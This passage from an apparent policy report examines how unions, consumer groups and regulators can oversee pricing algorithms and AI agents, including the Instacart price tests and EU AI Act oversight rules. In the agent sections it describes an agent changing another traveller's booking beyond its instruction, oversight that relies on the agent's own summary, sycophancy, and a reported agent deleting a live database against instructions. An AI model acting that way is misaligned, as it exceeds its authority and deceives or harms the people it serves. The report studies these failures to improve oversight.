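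| Had not published a draft law | Eight countries, including Denmark and Germany |

The first three rows come from Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, and the last from Simet and Bacciarelli, who wrote the day before the deadline and did not count Lithuania, so Haász's later list is probably more reliable.

Germany's delay is notable because its works councils are strong. In September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a driver there generally cannot use it to sue a private company such as Uber. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a case may take years.

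### People whom unions and works councils leave out

In Germany, works council agreements cover all employees in the workplace, including those who never joined a union, so the common objection that unions protect only their members mostly doesn't apply to them. The Writers Guild's contract likewise applied to anyone who did writing work under it. The bigger gap is that many workplaces have no works council. In 2015, 41% of German workers had one at their plant, according to figures that Findeisen and colleagues cite. The share was 89% in plants with more than 500 employees but 9% in those with five to 50.

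Works councils also naturally favour people who already have a job. In the robot study, plants with works councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time they adopted robots than plants without them, although total employment changed similarly in both. Protecting existing workers may therefore have kept some outsiders from getting jobs.

About 11% of the companies in the 2025 Weizenbaum survey used AI for a first screening of job applications. German works councils have a say in an employer's selection criteria, even when AI helps set them, so they can object to a rule that rejects people with gaps in their CVs. But applicants cannot vote in works council elections, and employees may not mind if the software rejects people who could compete for their jobs.

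Customers have even less influence. The airline's works council can negotiate over what the AI customer-service agent records about staff, but it has no duty to the passengers whose refunds the agent refuses.

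## Consumer organisations that test, complain and campaign

Consumer organisations can help people who have no works council, such as passengers refused a refund by an airline's AI agent. These organisations have compared products for decades, and some now compare how software treats different customers. A few also go to court, as one German organisation did over Meta's AI training. But most of their influence comes from publishing evidence that companies and regulators find hard to ignore.

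An investigation usually starts with a suspicion that no single customer can confirm. The consumer organisation recruits volunteers, has them all do the same thing at the same time, and publishes the differences in their results. It then takes the findings to the authorities, asks the public to support its demands, and checks whether the company has changed anything.

### How volunteers tested Instacart's prices

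The American grocery app Instacart bought Eversight in 2022 and began offering retailers Eversight's software for testing prices on shoppers. Instacart said on its website that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

Consumer Reports, the policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union ran five tests in September 2025, each at a different Safeway or Target shop. Four took place in hour-long video calls and one in a conference room in Washington. According to Groundwork Collaborative, researchers told the volunteers in each test which shop to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Because they all looked at the same shop at the same time, ordinary price changes during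 the day could not explain the differences in the prices they saw.

In total, 437 people submitted prices, but the researchers could use only 193 of the submissions (44%). Some volunteers left out screenshots, selected the wrong branch, or picked an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one.

Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Most shoppers fell into distinct groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. The groups had to be inferred, because no member could have known who else was getting the same prices.

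The online tests had about 45 usable submissions each. A random sample of 45 shoppers has a 98% chance of including someone from a price group that makes up 8% of shoppers, but only a 60% chance if the group makes up 2%, so the tests could easily have missed rare prices.

The volunteers were not a random sample. Many were active Consumer Reports members, and all had to manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. This makes the size of each price group uncertain, but two reliable screenshots are still enough to prove the main finding, that people saw different prices. A smaller check in November, with 88 volunteers and two products, found similar differences at four more chains, including Costco and Kroger.

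### Random prices or personal prices

Instacart said that it assigned customers to the tests at random and did not use personal or demographic data, and the results are consistent with that. The researchers found no meaningful price differences by age, race, gender, income or, where they had the information, how often shoppers used Instacart. People sitting in the same room in Washington also saw different prices, so their location was not the reason.

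But 193 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the researchers could not test for data they had not collected, such as browsing history. Instacart also acknowledged that food brands advertising on the app may use data on shoppers' behaviour when deciding on discounts. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, is right that the investigation did not show that personal data caused the differences.

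Random pricing is less worrying than personal pricing in one respect, because it does not single out people who are poor or desperate. But in a survey that accompanied the investigation, 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

### Where the $1,200 comes from

The most widely quoted result was that the price differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. The researchers took Instacart's own estimate of what such a household spends on groceries and multiplied it by the average difference in basket totals, about 7%:

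$363 a month × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

$17,424 × 7% ≈ $1,220

The 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets in each test. The table shows the totals the researchers reported.

| Shop | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
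| Safeway, Washington (first shop) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second shop) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

A simple average of these gaps is 6.3%, which would give about $1,100. The researchers may have given more weight to the larger tests.

The bigger problem is that a household would pay $1,200 more than another only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always got the highest total, while the other always got the lowest. If the tests were random and short, as Instacart said, most households would have got higher totals at some times and lower ones at others.

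It is also unclear which price was the standard one. Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of the volunteers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, so that may have been the standard price, and the other 38% may have been getting a discount. The investigation showed that people saw different prices, but not whether the tests made groceries more expensive on average.

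### Instacart's decision to stop

The three organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was "ending all item price tests on our platform", effective immediately. Fortune (2025) reports that Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected.

Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the investigation with prompting the decision. That is convincing, given the timing and Instacart's admission that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". But by then the company was under pressure from several sources. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in those two weeks, and on 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating the pricing software. A Consumer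 Reports petition, *Investigate Instacart's AI pricing of groceries* (2025), collected more than 42,000 signatures. The threat of a federal investigation may have worried Instacart more than the screenshots did, although it probably would not have arisen without them.

Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, so two customers can pay different amounts for the same eggs if only one gets an offer. The volunteers had already seen the apparent discount vary at one Washington Safeway, where everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99 but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

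That December, Instacart also agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle a separate FTC case about delivery charges and subscriptions. The refunds did not result from the investigation.

### How many pricing bills became law

Many American politicians have since proposed to ban personalised pricing, also known as "surveillance pricing". In July 2026 the law firm Skadden (2026) counted more than 50 such bills pending in 26 states. By late November only three states had enacted a ban.

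| Place | What happened | Whom the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Signed 28 April 2026 | Food retailers and delivery services |
| Connecticut | Signed 27 May 2026 | All retailers |
| New Jersey | Signed 23 July 2026 | Grocery sales |
| Colorado | Vetoed June 2026 | – |
| New York State | Passed June 2026, governor has until 31 December to sign | – |

Skadden gives the details for Maryland and Connecticut, and EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026) gives them for New Jersey. The Jersey Vindicator reports the Colorado veto, and Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026) gives the New York deadline. Business groups want New York's governor to veto the bill, and the state's attorney general is arguing against them (Clark, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, 2026).

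Seattle adopted a ban for large grocery retailers in autumn 2026, and in November New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban covering businesses of all kinds. It would fine companies up to $1,000 for each customer or transaction affected.

Legislators in Colorado, Georgia, Illinois and California, and a member of Congress, had introduced similar bills before the investigation appeared, so not all of this resulted from it. Its influence was clearer in Pennsylvania, where a state senator cited it when announcing a new bill. Maryland's governor and legislative leaders proposed their law in January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. That was weeks after Instacart's reversal, which suggests some influence but doesn't prove it.

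The bans also address a different practice from the one the volunteers found. They restrict prices based on personal data, so Instacart's price tests might have been legal under most of them if the company assigned prices at random. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that grocers, airlines and ride-sharing companies are thought to use personal pricing widely but that "public evidence is limited".

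In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies would have to disclose personalised pricing and the types of data behind it. Its chairman said it had no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026) presents the proposal as a result of the Instacart investigation, but the FTC had been studying the subject since 2024. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a study, and the FTC has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

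### Super-complaints in the UK

Consumer Reports could not make the FTC respond, but some UK organisations can require a regulator to answer them. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, government-approved consumer bodies such as Which? and Citizens Advice can make a super-complaint about a feature of a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Ofcom handles a newer kind of super-complaint, about online safety.

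Regulators met the deadline in all three of these cases, but the results varied.

| Super-complaint | Regulator's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Which?, April 2015: misleading supermarket promotions | July 2015: some misleading offers, but not on a large scale | Asda agreed in 2016 to change some promotions |
| Which?, September 2016: scams in which people transfer money to fraudsters | December 2016: more work needed before making banks liable | Banks had to refund most victims from October 2024 |
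| Citizens Advice, September 2018: higher prices for loyal customers | December 2018: the problem costs customers about £4 billion a year in five markets | From January 2022, home and motor insurers could not charge renewing customers more than new ones |

Victims of bank transfer scams waited eight years for a general right to a refund, although the regulator had answered Which? in under three months. Regulators have a deadline only for responding, and they can meet it by promising more research or explaining why they will do nothing.

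The 2018 case is the most relevant to algorithms because insurers used pricing models to raise premiums every year for customers who were unlikely to switch. A loyal customer could not see what a new customer with the same house would pay. The financial regulator had already begun looking at insurance pricing, so Citizens Advice was not solely responsible for the 2022 ban.

### BEUC's complaints across Europe

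The European consumer federation BEUC has no equivalent right to an answer from the European Commission, but its members can collect the same evidence in many countries and complain to several authorities at once.

In February 2021 BEUC complained about TikTok's hidden advertising and unfair terms. The Commission and national authorities negotiated with TikTok, and in June 2022 the company promised changes. BEUC thought the promises left several of its main concerns unresolved.

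A newer case concerns the largely automated systems that online platforms use to screen adverts. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* describes how BEUC and 13 consumer organisations looked for adverts for financial scams between December 2025 and March 2026. They reported 893 adverts in 13 countries to Meta, TikTok or Google. Google removed 60% of the adverts reported to it. TikTok removed 21% and said another 37% had gone before it could review them. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received.

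If TikTok's explanation is true, about 58% of the adverts reported to it disappeared, which is close to Google's rate. The consumer organisations decided for themselves which adverts were fraudulent and deliberately looked for scams, so the figures cannot show what share of all adverts are scams. The figures are better evidence of how the companies handle reports.

On 21 May 2026 BEUC and 29 of its members, from 27 countries, complained to the Commission and national regulators under the Digital Services Act. They asked for investigations, orders to comply and, if necessary, fines. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation. Even if fines follow, consumers already cheated through the adverts would have to seek their money elsewhere.

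A super-complaint is the better tool when a regulator is ignoring a problem, because the regulator must respond by a deadline. BEUC's approach is more useful against a company that runs the same system across Europe, since a failure that consumer organisations have recorded in 13 countries is harder to dismiss as a local mistake. It would help if BEUC's complaints also came with a deadline for a response.

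### Writing a standard for AI financial products

Testing whether an AI product is honest or fair is harder than comparing prices, because an organisation first has to decide what "honest" and "fair" mean in practice. In 2026 Consumer Reports published its Consumer Finance AI Standard, which has nine principles for AI products that give financial advice, make decisions about customers or act for them. Each principle has criteria and evaluation procedures.

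Some of the principles, such as security, privacy and non-discrimination, are familiar, but others go beyond what most laws require. The "duty of loyalty" requires a product to serve the customer's financial interests ahead of the company's. The "duty of vigor" requires it to inform customers of rights and options they may not know they have. Customers must also be able to understand, oversee and override what an AI system does on their behalf.

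The standard treats sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a failure of honesty. A tester could check for it by asking an investment assistant about the same risky fund twice, once neutrally and once while sounding excited about it. If the assistant calls the fund too risky the first time and a good choice the second, it fails. The tester needs no access to the model to do this. (Personal AI agents need further tests of loyalty, because they can spend a customer's money as well as advise her.)

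Consumer Reports based the standard on its earlier tests of payment, banking, cryptocurrency and investment apps. It also reviewed existing rules and more than 20 academic and regulatory sources, and consulted academics, regulators, non-profits and financial companies. Consulting companies probably makes the criteria more practical, but it gives them a chance to argue against criteria they would fail.

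The standard is voluntary, but it could matter if Consumer Reports publishes product ratings that customers use, or if a regulator adopts some of the criteria. For now it is more useful for testing products that people can try than for testing decisions made out of public view. A tester can question a budgeting app directly, but she would need a lender's records or many real applicants to find out whether the lender treats two parts of a city differently.

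### What consumer tests miss

Consumer organisations tend to investigate products that many people use and care about. The researchers chose Instacart because of its size, with nearly 300 million orders in 2024, and grocery prices are easy to understand. Software that assesses welfare claims affects fewer people, who may have more to lose, but it appeals less to a consumer magazine. It would also be harder to test, because volunteers can fill a shopping basket without buying anything but cannot safely make fake benefit claims. A self-employed plumber who needs a loan for his van may not count as a consumer.

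Funding affects these choices too. Consumer Reports received a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation for the Instacart work and the AI standard, and other foundations support its work on AI and privacy. BEUC gets part of its income from EU grants, and the Commission is one of the authorities it complains to. A group that needs donations and press coverage also has a reason to lead with its most alarming number, such as the $1,200 estimate. Neither the funding nor this incentive means that the findings are wrong.

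Volunteers' lack of access to company systems is a more serious limitation. They can show that prices differ, but usually not why, and they have to know what to compare. New York City's council cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Volunteers could test that claim by requesting the same ride on phones with full and nearly empty batteries, but few would have thought to do so without the whistleblower. The FTC can order companies to hand over the inputs and procedures behind their prices, so outside tests are often most valuable when they persuade a regulator to use such powers.

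Companies can also change their software faster than anyone can test it. More than three months passed between the first Instacart tests and publication, and by then the price tests at Target had ended. Repeating the tests every month would help, but it would take more than 5,000 hours a year to follow just five shops, with 437 volunteers each giving an hour a month. Automated test accounts would take less work, but they have no real shopping history, so a company that uses personal data to set prices might not treat them like real customers.

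## What representatives would need to oversee AI agents

The Instacart volunteers could compare prices because they all looked at the same shop at the same time. AI agents are harder to compare because an agent may handle the same request differently each time, pass through several companies' systems within a minute, and affect people who have never heard of it.

The further an agent moves from its own organisation's systems, the less that organisation can do to prevent a failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. A single organisation may govern all of them, as an employer can in its own warehouse. Several organisations may accept common rules, for example on a shared marketplace. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

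Like individuals, representatives have difficulty tracing a problem to the company responsible. A works council can negotiate over scheduling software because one employer can change it. But on the open internet, a representative may persuade one company to act and then find that the problem began at another.

### How one traveller's agent can cost another her seat

Suppose Jonas and his cousin Leila are flying to a wedding on Friday. Jonas booked both seats in one reservation through an online travel agency. On Wednesday he asks his personal AI agent to move his flight to Thursday. The agent logs in to his account and chooses a free change that applies to the whole reservation. The agency's software passes the change to the airline, which releases both Friday seats. Jonas gets a one-line summary saying he now flies on Thursday. Leila learns at the airport on Friday that her seat is gone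 and pays €280 for another ticket.

Four companies played a part in this: the agent's developer, the supplier of its AI model, the travel agency and the airline. Leila never accepted the developer's terms and does not know that an agent made the change.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests following a single action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the chance to contest it. It also audits 63 public documents about AI agents to see how much of this sequence a reader could reconstruct.

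| Stage | Question about Leila's seat | Documents that clearly covered the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Did Jonas authorise a change to her seat, and could he? | 17 |
| Action | Which command released the seat? | 40 |
| Trace | What records connect his request to her loss? | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone have stopped the change? | 6 |
| Validation | Who checked the change, and against what? | 4 |
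| Recovery | Can she get the seat or her money back? | 2 |
| Contestation | Who will review what happened? | 1 |

(For permission and action, the table uses the closest categories in the audit, "authority boundaries" and "tool mediation".)

Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form counted as contestability only if someone would review the complaint. Partial coverage was much more common, with 38 documents for recovery and 28 for contestability. The one clear case of contestability came from general work on AI design, not from a description of a working agent.

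Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, and one person did most of the coding. The sample shows only what organisations and researchers disclose. An airline may have an excellent complaints desk that no technical document mentions. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, in which researchers had little reason to describe complaints. But the pattern was the same in the other 17 documents, of which nine clearly described traces, one clearly described contestability and none clearly described recovery.

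*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest broad survey of developers' disclosures, also found large gaps. The researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. Developers may have published more since then, and the index does not cover agents launched in 2026.

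### Who could act for Leila, and what they would lack

Jonas's request covered one seat, but his password gave the agent access to two. A consumer organisation could test how agents handle such requests by giving pairs of volunteers shared bookings and asking several agents to move one person in each pair. The organisation would not have Jonas's instruction or the limits he had set. If the agent had belonged to his employer, a works council agreement could have stopped it from changing colleagues' bookings.

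A privacy group with Leila's mandate could ask the agency and the airline for her booking history to find the action that released her seat. The history might show only that someone used Jonas's account. Six of the 30 agents in the index appear to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, so even the agency may not know that an agent used the account.

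The developer's trace would show much more, but it also contains Jonas's messages and perhaps details from his other accounts, which Leila's right of access does not cover. An organisation such as noyb could complain to a data protection authority, but the authority would have to match entries from four companies that use different reference numbers and may delete their logs at different times.

A qualified entity might ask a court to order a checkpoint that makes the agent pause before it cancels anyone else's seat. The entity would need a legal duty to rely on and evidence of when the agent pauses now. According to Staufer and colleagues, four of the agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, so they might make a free booking change without asking. The wording of the request also matters, because Jonas will probably say yes if the agent asks "Shall I proceed?"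 without mentioning Leila.

Suppose the developer does check the result, but its checking software reads only the agent's summary. According to the summary, Jonas flies on Thursday, as he wanted, so the software approves the change. Checking the airline's passenger list would have shown that Leila had lost her seat. An expert working for a union or consumer organisation could judge whether the check was independent enough, but only if the developer disclosed what information the software uses and whether it can stop a change.

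Group litigants are the obvious representatives for recovering Leila's €280, which is too little to sue over alone. But they would have to find other travellers with the same problem, and they could not get her to the wedding. To get there, she needs someone at the airline who can restore her seat within hours.

A consumer advice service could help Leila contest the change by writing to all four companies, but each could say someone else was responsible. The developer can say that Jonas gave the instruction, the agency that it came from his account, and the airline that the agency requested the change. No company has a duty to review the whole sequence. Leila also can't use the developer's complaints procedure, which is open only to its users.

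### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for organisations that assess whether AI systems comply.

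The Act divides duties among the company that develops a model, the provider that puts an AI system on the market and the deployer that uses it professionally. Its rules don't cover private use, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, so Jonas has no duties under it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents make an existing problem worse, because each company in the chain lacks information that another holds.

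Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and scores borrowers, but not software that books travel. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a customer-service agent that gives refunds or changes orders as high-risk only if it plays a part in credit or insurance decisions. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover Jonas's agent even after they take effect.

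| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Group actions under Article 110 | 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Logs, human oversight and notice of decisions, for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
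| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI already applies, but it does not help Leila, because the agent never communicated with her.

The postponed rules also have a large exception. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules take effect for it, they will apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 might therefore be exempt for some time. Companies are also still waiting for most of the technical standards that would help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

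A representative may also have to deal with two regulators. If one company develops both the agent and its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent. National authorities handle most other cases, including the supervision of an unrelated business that uses the agent. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

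### Can a person follow what an agent does?

From December 2027, providers must design high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These rules assume that an overseer can understand what the system is doing soon enough to intervene.

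Reviewing every step an agent takes may be unrealistic. Suppose a recruitment agent handles 1,000 applications a day and takes 40 steps for each. At five seconds per step, reviewing one day's work would take about 56 hours, which is a full day's work for seven employees. An employer would be unlikely to buy an agent that needed this much oversight. The overseer will probably read summaries instead, which the agent may have written. If the agent also looks up applicants on other companies' websites, the overseer may not see what it found there.

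Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the oversight rules are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin by listing the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

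However, the Act does not require overseers to approve every step. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead people to click without thinking, and recommend pausing before changes that are serious or hard to reverse. The recruitment agent could stop before sending a rejection and show the recruiter the original application along with its summary. This seems a sensible way to apply the rule, as long as the recruiter has time to read the application.

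The provider's inventory would help here because it shows which actions need a pause. It would also help a union or works council because it lists the people the agent can affect. Logs alone are not enough. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, so a company could keep a complete record of a mistake that nobody was able to stop.

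### Identifying the agent and the action

An agent identifier tells a website which agent is making a request. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish a stable name and the internet addresses they use, which websites can check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. OpenAI creates each signature with a private key, and the website verifies it with OpenAI's published public key. With this signature, the travel agency could prove that ChatGPT Agent had sent a request, but not that Jonas had meant to move Leila's seat.

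Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites might block them. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent Comet, which did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. This is a fair argument for letting people use agents, but a much weaker one for disguising agents that change another person's booking. A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid dominant platforms from rejecting an agent merely because a competitor makes it.

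Privacy is a more serious objection. If Jonas's agent had its own permanent number, every website could recognise him. The identifier should therefore name the company that operates the agent, not the user.

An action identifier would be more useful to Leila's representative. The travel agency would assign a number to the booking change and send it to the developer and the airline, which would store it with their records. The airline would also print it on Leila's cancellation notice. Her representative could then ask every company about that action without reading the rest of Jonas's log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend such identifiers, with different views of the record for users, auditors and affected people.

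The number must be hard to guess. Six digits allow only a million combinations, so if 100,000 were in use, a stranger trying them at random would find a real booking about once in ten attempts. A long random number would prevent this, but the companies should still check who is asking. The main expense would be changing old booking systems to carry the number. An industry could begin with cancellations, payments and other actions where a mistake is serious.

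### Telling the people affected

Leila could have objected on Wednesday if the airline had told her about the change. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving affected people a short notice of the action, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. Ideally, the airline would write to Leila before releasing the seat and wait for her agreement before making the change.

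If people were notified of every change an agent made that affected them, the notices would soon become as easy to ignore as privacy policies. Suppose an agent service carries out ten million actions a month and 2% of them change something for another person, which would mean 200,000 notices. If only 5% of those changes were hard to reverse, a rule limited to them would require 10,000. The other changes could still appear in people's accounts without an alert.

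The airline may not have Leila's email address, because Jonas made the booking. Collecting contact details from every passenger to protect people would require the airline to hold more personal data. The airline could let passengers choose to leave an address that it would use only to notify them of changes. A notice could also reveal things about Jonas, so it should include the change to his reservation but not his reason for wanting to travel earlier.

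The law would also have to give Leila standing to challenge the change as an affected person, and name the company that must review it. The airline seems the best choice because it can restore the seat. The airline could then recover its costs from the developer or the agency if either had made the mistake.

### Registers and incident reports

A public register of agents, modelled on the register behind California's DROP platform, could list each operator, its agents' identifiers, the kinds of action they take and an address for complaints. Leila's representative could take the agent's identifier from the travel agency's records, look it up in the register and write to the operator.

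The EU's database for high-risk AI systems will not do this, because it lists systems rather than individual actions and would probably not include Jonas's agent. It also covers some systems in high-risk areas that their providers consider low-risk, but the July amendment reduced the information those providers must register.

A register would miss agents that people run themselves. Seven of the 30 products in the index have open-source agent software, which others could copy and change. Requiring every hobbyist to register would be costly and intrusive, and wouldn't stop a fraudster. A duty limited to companies that run agents for many users would cover fewer agents, but a regulator could enforce it.

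Incident reports can show whether Leila's problem has happened before. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of public events from 2022 to 2026. It merges duplicate reports and gives each record a permanent number, a supporting source and a quotation. In one record, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

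Nobody can tell from the registry how often agents fail, because it doesn't record how many agent tasks ended without a report. Fifty wrongly cancelled seats would be alarming among 10,000 booking changes but much less so among ten million. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but this is a share of reports, not a failure rate. It is also affected by the many demonstrations by security researchers, which rarely harm anyone, and it rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

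Its most useful finding for representatives is that agents often cause harm without an attacker. The full registry contains 92 such safety failures, 87 of which did harm. InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, has 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still cancel Leila's seat.

Leila's case would enter the registry only if someone, such as a consumer organisation, published it first. A public report can expose private details or teach attackers how to exploit a flaw, but removing names and withholding technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw would prevent much of this harm. The AI Act's compulsory incident reports cannot replace public reports, because they cover only serious incidents involving high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk.

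### Keeping logs and opening them to approved bodies

A representative can investigate only if the evidence still exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build agents to log their inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, and that the organisations deploying them protect these logs and make any tampering evident. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to rewrite all the later ones, and an outside body that held a recent hash would notice. However, the hashes cannot show whether the developer recorded the right things.

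The *Consensus* gives responsibility for keeping records consistent across organisations to whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. That works when one company coordinates all the agents. In Leila's case nobody did, so the four companies would need a shared action identifier or a law that assigns the job to one of them.

Employees' time would probably cost more than storage, because they would have to find the right log and remove other people's information. If each of ten million monthly tasks left a one-megabyte log, the developer would need ten terabytes of storage a month, which is little for a large company. Complete logs also create risks, because they may contain passwords and private messages, and an employer could use them to watch its staff.

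Shi and DiFranzo therefore want companies to limit what they keep, how long they keep it and who may see it. A developer could delete full logs after a few weeks but keep a short record of each consequential action for a year. If Leila or her representative complained, the developer would have to keep the relevant log. A complaint would come too late for someone who discovered the harm after the full log was deleted, but the short record would at least show which company to ask.

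One traveller's log may show a mistake without showing that it is part of a pattern. Suppose an agent wrongly moves a companion's seat in one of every 2,000 booking changes. A consumer organisation with 200 randomly chosen records of such changes would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a case, while a pool of 100,000 records should contain about 50. The affected companions form an inferred group, so the organisation could not find them simply by advertising.

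Article 77 of the AI Act already lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain, through the market surveillance authority, documents kept under the Act if they need them for their work. The article does not extend to noyb, unions or consumer organisations. The documents may also not include records of what happened to each traveller.

Lawmakers could extend access to approved private bodies and add pooled records of consequential actions. Approved researchers could search the records on a protected server without copying them, and the server could withhold results for very small groups. Companies would still worry about their trade secrets, and travellers about a central store of their movements. Companies could instead keep the records on their own servers and each run the same approved query. This would avoid a central store but make it harder to follow one action across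 companies.

Approval should depend partly on whether a representative can keep travel records secure and interpret them correctly. The EU already checks whether qualified entities are independent and open about their funding, but those checks do not show whether they can handle the records. A small consumer organisation might need public money to hire a data specialist before it could use them.

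## Personal AI agents that watch other systems for their users

An agent like the one that lost Leila her seat could also monitor other companies' systems for her. In principle, it could read every contract she accepts, compare her prices with other offers, notice unusual charges, send access requests, write complaints and negotiate. If everyone had such an agent, individual monitoring might start to work, and people might need unions and consumer organisations less.

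### How many people have one

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Meta's chief executive gave these figures to investors. Ten million people is roughly 3% of the two countries' population. The most common use was shopping.

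OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also appeared in September, at first only with a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December OpenAI added them to its $20 plan and opened them to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). No comparable user figure is available for Dots.

OpenAI advertises monitoring as one of the things a Dot can do. In one example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a Dot notices that a television has become $300 cheaper since the user bought it, and requests a refund once the user approves.

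### From a higher internet bill to a complaint

Suppose the warehouse worker's internet bill rises from €35 to €41 a month. Her agent notices the payment, reads the contract and finds that the provider may raise prices only in line with inflation, which was 3%. The bill should be about €36, so she is overpaying by roughly €5 a month, or €60 a year. The agent finds a competitor that charges €31 and asks her provider to correct the bill.

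The provider's chatbot answers that prices "reflect network costs". With her approval, the agent sends an access request for the data behind the increase. A month later the provider supplies her address and payment history but no explanation. The agent drafts two complaints, one to the data protection authority about the incomplete reply and one to the telecoms regulator about the price. She reads both and sends them.

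| Obstacle | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|
| Reading contracts and bills | It takes seconds |
| Knowing the rules and deadlines | Mostly solved, if the agent gets the law right |
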